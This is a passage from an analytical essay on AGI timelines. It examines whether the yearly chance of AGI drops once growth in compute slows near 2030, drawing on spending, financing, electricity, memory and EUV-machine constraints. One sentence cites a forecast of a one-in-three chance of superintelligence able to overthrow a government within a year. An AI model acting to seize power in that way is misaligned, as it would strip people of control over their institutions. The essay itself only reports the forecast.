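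In each of the five cases, the chance drops by two-thirds all at once. The forecaster's overall chance declines smoothly only because they don't know which case is real. A published forecast that declines gently after 2028 is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster expects compute to slow gently. For the same reason, news about chip factories could reasonably change a forecast a lot. In this example, a forecaster who learned at the start of 2030 that growth had just slowed would have to cut their chance for that year from 6.6% to 3.0%.

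### Whether the chance follows growth in compute or its level

This argument assumes that AGI comes from raising effective compute to untried levels. A commenter on Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* (2025), a sceptical set of predictions about AI, stated this assumption. The commenter expected scaling to slow sometime between 2028 and 2034 and put more probability of AGI on the years before about 2030 than on those after, but only "to the extent that scaling contributes to this probability".

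AGI might instead depend on an insight, such as a way for AI to learn from as few examples as people do. The yearly chance of AGI would then depend on how many researchers are looking for that insight and how much compute they have for experiments. Neither has to fall when growth in compute slows. If the chip industry stopped expanding in 2030, researchers in 2031 would still have more compute than in any earlier year.

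In a reply to Patel's 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a human lifetime involves perhaps 3 × 10²³ FLOP of computation. He noted that developers would soon train models with 10²⁷, over 3,000 times as much. He argued that if an AI could learn as efficiently as the best humans with about as much compute as a brain uses, existing hardware would be enough to make it vastly superhuman. Either AI needs more compute than a brain to learn that well, or developers have yet to find a method that would let it.

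If the missing ingredient is a method, researchers can already test candidates cheaply. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second at its usual precision, and large training runs typically achieve around 40% of that. At that rate, a thousand H100s would perform a human lifetime's worth of computation in about nine days, which would cost roughly $400,000 at $2 per chip per hour. The 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 could have done it in under a minute. On this view, developers passed the important compute threshold years ago, and the yearly chance of AGI now depends on how many good ideas people try.

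The simplest way to allow for this is to add a constant to the formula, representing the chance of an insight that doesn't depend on growth. Suppose the yearly chance before the slowdown is 9%, with 6 points from new scale and 3 from insight. When growth falls from 12x to 2.25x, the part from scale shrinks to about 2 points and the part from insight stays at 3. The yearly chance then falls to about 5%, which is a little under a half cut instead of a two-thirds cut. If nearly all of the chance comes from insight, it hardly falls.

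Davidson considered a pure version of this idea, in which each year of one researcher's work counts as a trial, so the number of trials a year stops growing when the number of researchers does. He rejected this version because it implies too much confidence after long failure. If the number of researchers kept growing exponentially, someone using it would think AGI just as likely to arrive the next year even after a thousand years of failure.

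Davidson preferred to count each 1% increase in all the research done so far as one trial, because he thought the same amount of further work adds less once people have tried more. This gives a result between the two views. If the number of researchers had been growing 11% a year, his preferred estimate, and then levelled off, the yearly number of trials would take nearly ten years to halve.

The same approach works for compute. Davidson wrote that the ideal measure would probably be all the compute ever used in AI research and development, but that he used the largest training run because it is easier to measure and forecast. If developers had been tripling their compute use each year and then held it constant, the largest training run might stop growing, and his measure would then give no further trials. With the ideal measure, trials per year would fall to 67% of the old rate in the first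 year, 38% in the second and 27% in the third. The faster an input has been growing, the sooner trials drop after growth stops. Compute has grown so fast that most of the fall would come within about three years, even if the chance of AGI depended on accumulated experiments and not on record-breaking runs.

The insight view also assumes that people can have the insight at any scale. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, disputed this in a 2025 interview with Patel. Patel had suggested that reasoning turned out to be easy, because developers added it to an existing language model with roughly 1% more compute. Besiroglu replied that it looked easy only because of everything that had already been built. In 2015, a team that wanted a reasoning model would have needed tens of thousands of chips, trillions of words of training data and ways to run the model cheaply enough to be useful, and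 each tenfold increase in scale would have posed new engineering problems. If the remaining insights are like that one, they become available as compute grows, and they will arrive more slowly when that growth slows.

Besiroglu's account seems to fit the history of language models better, and evidence that some algorithmic gains are larger at larger scale also supports it. But the methods in that history were found by people who were scaling up. Hardly anyone was trying to find a very different method with much less compute, so we can't tell from this history whether it was possible. A forecaster should probably keep a constant term in the formula, which makes the fall after 2030 smaller than a purely proportional formula would give.

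### Erdil's case for a longer wait

Ege Erdil and Besiroglu worked together at Epoch AI before co-founding the automation company Mechanize. Erdil is now a researcher at Google DeepMind. In the 2025 interview, he expected AI to be able to do everything a remote worker does by around 2045, and Besiroglu expected this about five years earlier.

They start by counting capabilities. Over about ten years, developers increased training compute by nine or ten orders of magnitude, and AI gained roughly three big abilities: playing complex games, using language, and reasoning about mathematics and code. That is about one for every three orders of magnitude. Besiroglu suggested that AI might still lack several others, including staying coherent over very long tasks, acting independently, and understanding images and sound as fully as people do. He estimated that compute could grow by perhaps three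 or four more orders of magnitude before further scaling would take a sizeable share of the world's output.

Erdil and Besiroglu didn't say exactly how many abilities were missing. If there were three, AI would need nine more orders of magnitude of training compute to acquire them. Growth of 4x a year would supply four of those by about 2031. The other five would take 17 years at 2x a year and 28 years at 1.5x, so AI would acquire the last ability between the late 2040s and about 2060. This is the scaling-window argument with a more distant threshold, and it has the same structure as the bell-curve example above. Erdil and Besiroglu expected growth in compute to slow well before AI had every ability it needed.

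In his report, Davidson calculated how much missing abilities can matter if they are independent of one another. He gave each one an optimistic starting chance and assumed that researchers had been trying to achieve it since 1956. With one ability still missing in 2020, the probability of AGI by 2036 was 20%. With three missing, it was 0.8% by 2036 and only 22% by 2120. Davidson called independence an aggressive assumption. I agree, because a better general training method tends to improve many abilities at once. Patel made this point in his replies to critics in November 2026, using the example of the transformer, which researchers invented to improve translation but which also worked for predicting text and generating images.

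The count of abilities also depends heavily on how they are divided. Besiroglu noted that the same record shows about one big ability every three years. At that rate, three more would take only nine years, though he pointed out that the earlier ones came while compute was growing unusually fast.

Erdil's other main argument is that people underestimate how much jobs involve. Booking flights and hotels takes up a small part of a travel agent's day, so an AI that can book flights doesn't replace a travel agent. He gave the example of Anthropic's Claude model, which could have told a player how to get through a cave in *Pokémon Red* but got stuck there for 48 hours when it played the game. He thought AI was still very far from being able to play an unfamiliar game from the online store Steam. Besiroglu said that an AI finishing such a game would be a substantial reason to change his mind.

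Erdil has since shortened his timelines somewhat. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil now expects AI by 2027 to be able to beat any game on Steam, a task he used in 2025 to show how far off AGI was, and to control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. His median date for full automation is 2040. That isn't directly comparable with his 2045 date for remote work. It is even less comparable with his median for when the US economy grows more than 5% a year, which *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives as 2055–2060. If full automation includes physical work, it is a harder target than remote work, and his view has changed by more than the five years between 2045 and 2040.

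Erdil also gives about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert. He disagrees with people who expect AGI sooner mostly about the software-only singularity, the idea that AI could improve itself very rapidly on a fixed amount of compute. He thinks the evidence for this is too weak to justify high confidence. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who took the other side in Patel's November discussion, puts the chance above 50%. He thinks AI companies are slightly more likely than not to automate AI research fully in 2027. He expects progress to accelerate after that, so that AI would soon overcome weaknesses such as its need for so much data. AI could then also work on the missing abilities Erdil lists. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Erdil also named as disagreeing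 with him, is less confident that it will come so soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance, on the current path, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year.

Another objection to Erdil is that he ignores a trend. He told Patel in 2025 that nobody can simply extrapolate a trend to the date of full automation, because AI had automated so little of the economy. 80,000 Hours instead extrapolates the length of the coding, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that AI can complete. This length used to double every seven months and now doubles every four, which suggests that AI will be able to do most virtual jobs by the early 2030s. That is a reasonable case that a trend exists, but the same article expects growth in compute to start slowing around 2028–2032.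 If task lengths have grown because compute has, the extrapolation relies on growth that may have ended by the early 2030s. The trend therefore supports a high chance of AGI inside the window more than it supports any date just after it.

Erdil's numbers may imply a falling yearly chance, even though he is a sceptic. He gives a 20% chance before 2029, which is about 10% a year, and an even chance by 2040, which requires only about 4% a year after that. This calculation assumes that AI better than any expert and full automation are the same event, which may not be true. In the discussion he also gave a looser range of 10–20% for a software-only singularity over the next three years. At the bottom of that range, the yearly chance would rise slightly, from about 3.5% to 5%. If the yearly chance does fall, slower growth in compute would be only part of the reason. A software-only singularity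 would not need more chips, so the slowdown would not prevent one. Erdil's chance for it would fall mainly because three years of heavily automated research had passed without producing it.

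## Money: how long spending on compute can keep multiplying

The yearly chance of AGI will fall around 2030 only if growth in compute slows, and spending is the part of that growth with the clearest limit. Companies have raised spending on the largest training runs about 2.5x a year, and 80,000 Hours estimates that total spending on AI chips doubles every year. The world economy grows by a few percent a year. If AI spending kept doubling from its present level, it would exceed the whole economy within a decade, so the doubling has to stop before then.

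Compute would keep growing after spending slows because chips improve. Suppose spending rose only 5% a year, roughly in line with the world economy in dollar terms, while each dollar bought 30% more computing power every year. The total computing power of the chips made each year would then grow about 1.37x a year, compared with 2.5x recently. In orders of magnitude, that is about a third of the recent rate.

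### How few doublings are left

Most of the money passes through the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent $31 billion on buildings and equipment (capital expenditure, or capex) a decade ago and $359 billion in 2025, an average increase of about 28% a year, according to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026). Most of the rise is recent. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*, which also counts Oracle, finds growth of 70% a year since March 2023.

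Spending has grown even faster in 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the four companies' quarterly reports and finds that they spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720–740 billion in the full year. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amazon alone plans to spend about $220 billion and Microsoft about $170 billion.

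These totals include some spending unrelated to AI and leave out private and foreign companies. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) corrects for both, mainly by subtracting what the hyperscalers spent in 2022 and adding what other companies spend. It estimates about $1 trillion worldwide in 2026, or 0.9% of world output. The US share is $581 billion, or 1.8% of US output.

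Two more doublings would take the worldwide figure to 3.6% of today's output, and a third to 7.2%. Goldman Sachs puts the peak of investment in earlier general-purpose technologies at 2–5% of GDP. The United States would pass the top of that range on its second doubling. After a third, it would be investing about $4.6 trillion a year in AI. That is more than the $4.3 trillion Axios reported in February for all investment by American businesses, including offices, factories, machinery and software.

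The next table extends the 2026 share at three rates of growth, assuming that the world economy grows 5% a year in dollars.

| Growth in AI investment | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7x a year | 1.5% | 2.4% | 3.8% | 6.2% |
| 2x a year | 1.7% | 3.3% | 6.2% | 12% |
| 2.5x a year | 2.1% | 5.1% | 12% | 29% |

Investment passes 5% of world output between 2028 and 2030 in all three rows. A society that expected AI to do most cognitive work might well invest more than 5%, but a higher limit would not add much time. If investment grows 2x a year, going from 5% to 10% takes about 13 months.

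Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips, total capital spending would have to more than double every year to keep their compute growing 4x a year, even as chips improve. Epoch AI thinks spending could grow that fast from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

Financial analysts expect spending to level off much sooner. The consensus in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* rises from $777 billion in 2026 to $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. If that happened, spending would stop multiplying in 2027, with AI investment still well below 2% of world output. But these forecasts have a poor record. The analysts' consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July,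 according to Reuters figures in The Next Web (2026). Amazon and Google have both said they will spend considerably more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four largest spenders will probably reach $1 trillion between them. The forecasts are probably flat after 2027 because analysts know little about those years.

### What sceptics expected investors to do

In 2024 and 2025, people usually argued that investors would refuse to keep paying well before AI took up several percent of world output. A training run costs much less than the cluster it runs on. 80,000 Hours estimates that a run with about 1,000 times GPT-4's compute, which it expects to be possible around 2028, would cost roughly $6 billion, while the cluster would cost about $60 billion. The owner can use the cluster for other work before and after the run, but somebody has to pay for it up front. In 2025, Todd and Nesov both doubted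 that companies could keep multiplying that spending.

According to Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race*, David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia calculated that AI needed $600 billion a year in revenue to justify the infrastructure companies were building, when it was earning $50–100 billion.

The argument depends on the predictions that AI revenue would grow too slowly and that investors would hold back until it caught up. By late 2026, both looked wrong, at least so far.

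*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August 2026. It points out that technology companies earning more than $1 billion very rarely even double their revenue in a year. 80,000 Hours calculates that frontier AI revenue grew 3x in 2024 and 4.7x in 2025, and at a yearly rate of 5.5x in the first nine months of 2026.

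The two companies count their sales differently. When a customer buys access through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full price and OpenAI records only its own share. Anthropic has grown faster, so its method probably makes the combined growth look somewhat stronger than it was, but this can't explain a fiftyfold increase in under three years.

Developers have put much of this money into compute. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending was growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its revenue that quarter was $17.0 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), so it spent the equivalent of almost 60% of its revenue on compute. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified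 that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

### Lending ahead of revenue

Investors also committed money before the revenue arrived. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in American data centres, when its revenue run rate was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) found nearly $50 billion of debt financing for that plan, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue jumped in early 2026.

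The largest part is $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the chips. Broadcom, which profits from selling the chips, has also promised to cover most remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt. Other companies borrowed another $15.2 billion to build the data centres, and Google is guaranteeing part of the rent.

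Investors lent the remaining $4.5 billion without Broadcom's guarantee, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt. So some lenders were willing to depend on Anthropic and the resale value of its chips without charging an extreme rate. But that was only 13% of the chip loan. Investors lent the rest against Broadcom's credit, and Broadcom can't guarantee ever larger sums without becoming a riskier borrower itself.

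Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on frontier compute in the near term. Broadcom and the lenders describe the deal as the start of a programme for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. Epoch AI estimates that one gigawatt of data centre costs $38 billion to build, including chips, so 20 gigawatts would cost about $760 billion. Investors haven't committed that money yet, but a few years ago sceptics thought sums of this size would be impossible to raise.

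Anthropic then went public in November 2026 and raised $81 billion. According to Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026), it was the biggest IPO ever. The money would cover about two years of Anthropic's compute at its third-quarter rate, but only about nine months if compute spending kept growing 4x a year. Even a record share sale therefore can't sustain this growth for long without rising revenue. Rijo reports that Anthropic has already committed to $895.4 billion of compute, about 13 times its annualised third-quarter revenue.

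At present, a shortage of chips and data centres seems to limit buyers more than a shortage of money. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity, and its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply. Epoch AI noted in May that the price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% during the year. If investors' money had been the constraint, rents would more likely have fallen.

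### How money could still run out early

The hyperscalers have mostly paid for the build-out from their own cash, and they have now used nearly all of it. Capital spending at five of them was growing about 70% a year while cash from operations grew 23%, according to Epoch AI figures reported by The Decoder. Companies could sustain that difference for several years by putting a rising share of their cash into data centres, but only until all of it was committed. By the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google and Meta were each spending more than they took in. Over the previous twelve months, the four largest spenders had $62 billion left after capital spending, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

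To keep raising spending faster than their cash flow grows, these companies must borrow or sell shares. Alphabet has already raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon's chief executive told investors, "We can fund this plan." In October, Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day after its results, although slower growth in its search business seems to have worried investors at least as much as its spending. That slowdown also matters for AI spending, because older businesses such as search pay for much of the build-out.

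AI revenue growth also appears to be slowing. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI ended November with a revenue run rate of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below its own target. Growth between the second and third quarters had been 50%. OpenAI was also struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after reducing both the amount and the valuation it sought. It expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026. A source told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would last almost three years at that rate.

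Two flat months at one company are weak evidence about the whole industry. The report relies on anonymous sources and partly attributes the stall to a poorly received model, and customers who left OpenAI may now be paying Anthropic or Google. But Anthropic's growth also slowed in the third quarter, and the company went from an operating profit to a loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). With OpenAI at $50 billion, Anthropic would have needed a run rate close to $100 billion by the end of November for their combined revenue to keep tripling every year. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year.

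Investment could be forced to slow even while revenue is growing quickly. Worldwide AI investment of $1 trillion is about five times the generative AI industry's yearly revenue, which You and Bye put at nearly $200 billion. Some of that gap is reasonable, since data centres earn money for years and companies such as Meta also use AI chips to improve their advertising. If revenue keeps tripling every year and investment grows 1.7x, revenue catches up in a little under three years, at around $4.5 trillion. If revenue only doubles every year, catching up takes nearly ten years, by which time investment would be larger than the world economy. Investors would have to slow down long before then, although almost no company of this size has sustained yearly doubling.

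A revenue slowdown would affect later training runs more than the next ones. 80,000 Hours thinks that even if revenue stopped growing now, some company would still attempt a $10 billion run, because nearly large enough clusters already exist. You and Bye add that revenue would keep rising for a while even if the models stopped improving, as more people adopted them. They think that if revenue passed $300 billion within a year and the models then stopped improving, AI would eventually become a trillion-dollar industry. An industry of that size might support investment at about today's level, but not several more doublings of it.

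If hyperscalers could raise spending only as fast as their cash flow, at 23% a year, and chips kept improving 30% a year, the total computing power of the chips made each year would grow 1.6x annually. That is about half the recent rate, measured in orders of magnitude. This slowdown could happen by 2028 even if factories could make far more chips. The yearly chance of AGI would then fall, both because developers would be adding compute more slowly and because weak revenue would suggest that AI was further from replacing human work than investors had thought. If revenue instead reached the trillions that further scaling requires, AI would probably already be doing a large share of cognitive work, so AGI would be close or already here. A shortage of money is therefore most likely in the futures where AGI has not arrived by 2030, which are the ones the scaling-window argument is about.

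## Electricity and chips: what physically limits growth around 2030

Companies that can raise the money still have to find chips to buy and electricity to run them. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, from August 2024, examines in detail whether developers could keep increasing training compute 4x a year. On that trend, the largest training run of 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. Epoch AI considered four possible obstacles, including the supply of chips and electricity, and estimated the largest run that each would allow.

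| Possible limit | Supply expected by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 1–5 gigawatts (GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electricity across several US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents for training | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (word fragments or their equivalent) | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
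| Latency | Today's networks and batch sizes | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The electricity estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that took 16,000 H100s and 27 megawatts to train. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times as large. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, lower-precision arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts. That is probably too much for one site, but a company could split the run between several.

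Latency limits how large a training run of fixed length can be, because the model processes data in batches, one after another, and each batch needs a minimum time to pass through the model's layers. Larger batches help up to a point, but beyond it the extra data teaches the model very little. Epoch AI estimated that the maximum size is at least 15 times what the trend implies for 2030, so latency is unlikely to constrain training this decade.

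Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. Electricity would run short first and chips second.

Training runs have since stayed close to the trend. Grok 4, released in July 2025, used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If training compute keeps growing 4x a year, a run 400 times larger, at 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, would be possible by about November 2029. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 follow-up, still judged growth to 2030 feasible, and listed shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown. 80,000 Hours argues that reinforcement learning has made data a less pressing limit. The biggest change is that chips now look scarcer than electricity.

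### Why companies can probably buy the electricity

AI data centres have grown much faster than the forecasts available in 2024 implied. Epoch AI expected US data centres of all kinds to grow from about 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030, with 30 GW available for AI. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centres, put AI capacity in North America at only about 3 GW at the end of 2023. A later Epoch AI study used 5 GW as its US baseline.

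Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, estimated in a March 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*) that American data centres would add about 20 GW in 2026. This counts only the power the servers draw. Cooling and electrical losses add another 20–30%.

Given spending figures, 20 GW seems somewhat high. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of AI data centre capacity costs $38 billion, while Dylan Patel estimates about $50 billion. At those prices, the $581 billion that Goldman Sachs expects the United States to invest in AI in 2026 would pay for 12–15 GW. That single year of investment would still buy 40–50% of the capacity Epoch AI had expected AI to have by 2030. Individual sites have grown quickly too, with the record for computing capacity in one data centre doubling every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's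 *AI scaling*.

Companies can afford expensive new sources of electricity because power is a small part of what AI costs. Dylan Patel estimates that an H100 costs $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years. Doubling the price of electricity would raise that to about $1.50. The most efficient gas plants cost around $1,500 per kilowatt to build, but only three companies make the turbines for them. A data-centre owner could instead pay $3,500 per kilowatt for less efficient generators, which would come to $3.5 billion for a one-gigawatt data centre that costs $50 billion.

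Owners are therefore turning to adapted aircraft engines, ship engines, fuel cells, and solar panels with batteries. They often build these next to the data centre to avoid the wait for a grid connection. In 2024, that wait was about five years for a new US power plant, and a transmission line took about ten years to complete. Dylan Patel expects roughly half of the capacity added at the end of the decade to have its own power supply.

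He also thinks the existing grid has spare capacity. Utilities build enough plants to meet demand on the hottest day of summer, when it is 10–20% above average, and much of that capacity sits idle for the rest of the year. If batteries or small backup plants covered the peaks, data centres could use perhaps 200 GW of a grid of about 1,000 GW, though he concedes regulations would make this difficult.

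These arguments are convincing for tens of gigawatts a year but much weaker for hundreds. Suppose chipmakers produced 200 GW of AI chips in one year, which is Dylan Patel's upper limit for 2030. Including cooling and losses, they would need about 250 GW. If the United States kept its present share of AI data centres, which he puts at over 70%, it would have to supply about 175 GW of new power in a year. Its gas capacity grew by an average of 25 GW a year between 2000 and 2010. The grid's spare capacity, which the country could use only once, would cover little more than one year of such growth.

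Workers could also run short. About 5,000 people were building OpenAI's 1.2 GW site in Abilene. At that ratio, 100 GW would take over 400,000 workers, half the number of electricians in the US. Dylan Patel agrees that labour is a "humongous constraint", but he expects factories in Asia to ship data centres in large prebuilt sections. Electricity therefore probably won't be the main limit in the next two or three years, but it could be again if chip production grew as much as possible.

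### How AI chips outgrew the chip industry

The computing power of new AI chips has grown about 2.5x a year, while TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, expanded its total capacity by only 8% a year between 2014 and 2023, according to Epoch AI. AI chip production could grow much faster because it started from a tiny share of that capacity. In 2024, the two million H100s that Nvidia was expected to sell needed only about 5% of the wafers, the silicon discs that chips are made on, from TSMC's "5-nanometre" process. (Smaller numbers denote newer processes, which fit more circuitry into the same area.) A product that uses 5% of the wafers can grow 20-fold without a new factory by displacing other products.

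In 2024, the main obstacle to making more AI chips was packaging, a later step that joins the processor to its memory. Packaging was easier to expand, and TSMC planned to increase its capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month to about 35,000 that year. Epoch AI therefore expected packaging and memory to limit AI chip production, and assumed that about 20% of advanced wafers would go to AI chips through 2030.

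AI has already taken a large share of TSMC's 3-nanometre output. Apple took about 90% of that output in 2023. By 2027, Nvidia will have more than 70%, according to SemiAnalysis figures that Dwarkesh Patel cited in an interview. Nvidia has also become the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix, a leading memory maker. When Google asked TSMC for more chips for 2026, Dylan Patel believes, TSMC could offer only 5–10% more.

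Once AI uses nearly all the advanced manufacturing capacity, AI computing power can grow only as fast as factories expand and chips improve. Dylan Patel's figures suggest that phones and PCs still have some capacity to give up, although he says they don't. Phones still use TSMC's newest process, 2-nanometre, which AI chips will move to later, and he estimates that consumer devices account for more than half of memory demand. AI could perhaps double its share of memory, but it can't repeat the 20-fold gain.

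### Memory shortages and the time to build a factory

Phones and PCs are currently losing out to AI most in memory. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make by stacking layers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers. High-bandwidth memory holds only a quarter to a third as much data per unit of wafer area as ordinary DRAM, so each gigabyte made for AI displaces three or four gigabytes for phones and PCs.

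Dwarkesh Patel asked whether AI could use ordinary memory and run more slowly. Dylan Patel answered that too little data would reach the processor, leaving expensive hardware idle most of the time. A stack of the newest high-bandwidth memory transfers about 2.5 terabytes a second. Ordinary memory connected along the same length of the chip's edge transfers 64 to 128 gigabytes a second, or 20 to 40 times less.

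Memory prices had roughly tripled in the year before the interview. Dylan Patel projected that phone sales would fall from 1.1 billion to about 800 million in 2026, and to 500 or 600 million in 2027. The decline he projected for 2026 now looks too steep. The market researcher IDC expects phone shipments to fall by about 14% in 2026, according to Android Authority (December 2026), which also reports that AI uses about half of available memory capacity. Consumers have given up less memory than he expected, so a little more could be diverted to AI later.

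Manufacturers can't respond quickly because a chip factory takes two or three years to build. Data centres can be much faster, and Amazon has built them in as little as eight months. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and built almost nothing. Even after AI pushed up prices, they took another three to six months to start building, so Dylan Patel expects no significant new memory factories until late 2027 or 2028. Meanwhile, memory makers are buying old factories and fitting more machines into the ones they have.

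ASML's statements to investors fit this account. In April, ASML (2026) said that demand for chips was outpacing supply and that its customers were accelerating their expansion plans. On a call with investors in July, its executives discussed 75% growth in its memory business, according to StatementDog's transcript, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). They attributed the growth to expansion in both high-bandwidth and ordinary memory, and to new generations of memory that need more steps on ASML's machines.

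### How many chips the EUV machines allow

Dylan Patel expects ASML's EUV machines to be the scarcest input by 2028 or 2029. Advanced chips have so many layers that each wafer passes through these machines many times. He calculated how many AI chips the world's EUV machines could support in 2030, measuring the chips by the power they draw:

1. One gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers from the 3-nanometre process, 6,000 from the 5-nanometre process and 170,000 wafers of memory.
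2. Each 3-nanometre wafer needs about 20 EUV exposures, which makes 1.1 million. The other wafers bring the total to roughly 2 million, which implies about five exposures for each memory wafer.
3. A machine exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it makes about 590,000 exposures a year.
4. Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4 machines per gigawatt, which he rounds to 3.5.
5. Factories already have 250 to 300 machines. He expected ASML to make about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and 100 a year by 2030, for a total of about 700.
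6. If AI used all 700, they could produce 200 GW of chips a year.

When he made this calculation, he put production at 20 to 30 GW a year. Goldman Sachs' estimate of $1 trillion in global AI investment, divided by $38–50 billion per gigawatt, gives a similar 20 to 26 GW. The machines therefore allow yearly output to grow seven- to tenfold between 2026 and 2030. Later chips will also do more computation per watt, so output measured in computing power could grow even more.

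ASML plans to expand faster than he assumed. ASML (2026) announced in July that it could make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, planned to add 30% for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. That would be about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, so ASML would reach his end-of-decade rate two years early. By October, it was considering an increase of more than 30% for 2028. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) quotes chief executive Christophe Fouquet as saying that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand. Some customers already wanted to order machines for 2029 and 2030.

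The table compares his forecast with two versions of ASML's plan, one in which production stays level after 2028 and another in which it keeps rising 30% a year. Both start from 275 machines. The last row shows how fast the total would grow in 2031 if ASML made as many new machines as in 2030.

| | Dylan Patel's forecast | ASML's plan, then level | ASML's plan, then 30% more a year |
|---|---|---|---|
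| Machines made in 2028 | about 90 | 110 | 110 |
| Machines made in 2030 | 100 | 110 | 186 |
| Total at the end of 2030 | about 700 | 755 | 864 |
| Most AI chips they could make in a year | 200 GW | 216 GW | 247 GW |
| Growth in the total in 2031 | 14% | 15% | 22% |

Even the most ambitious version raises the ceiling by less than a quarter, because most of the machines in use in 2030 will be ones that factories already have or that ASML will deliver by 2028.

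The number of wafers and exposures per gigawatt is the less certain part of the calculation. It comes from Dylan Patel's firm SemiAnalysis, which sells data on chip supply and so has a commercial interest in people worrying about shortages. Patel's figures for ASML have held up fairly well, which is a reason to take his others seriously, but his phone forecast is a reason for some caution.

Actual production may stay well below 200 GW because the machines also need factories. Producing 200 GW would take about 12 million advanced wafers a year, more than five times the 2.2 million that Epoch AI estimated TSMC could make on its 3- and 5-nanometre processes in early 2024. TSMC would have to expand those processes by about 33% a year for six years. Epoch AI expected advanced wafer production to grow 5–20% a year, and calculated that TSMC's total capacity might grow 27% a year if it increased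 its capital spending by 50% every year. At 20% annual growth, TSMC could supply only about 110 GW in 2030, although Samsung and Intel could add to that.

Investors would also have to pay $7.6–10 trillion a year for 200 GW, at $38–50 billion per gigawatt. That is roughly 6–7% of world output in 2030, above the 2–5% at which earlier technology booms peaked.

### When the machines would limit growth, and by how much

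Chips' calculations per watt have risen by about 30% a year. For computing power to grow 2.5x a year, the gigawatts of chips made each year must therefore grow about 1.9x annually. Starting from 25 GW in 2026, chipmakers would have to produce 48 GW of chips in 2027, 92 GW in 2028, 177 GW in 2029 and 340 GW in 2030.

On ASML's current plan, its machines could support about 150 GW in 2028 and 185 GW in 2029. If all of them could be used for AI, growth would continue at the recent rate until about the end of 2029. If half of them were used for other products, AI would reach the limit in 2028. Both dates fall within 2028 to 2032, the period in which the scaling window would close. The calculation doesn't assume that investors lose interest.

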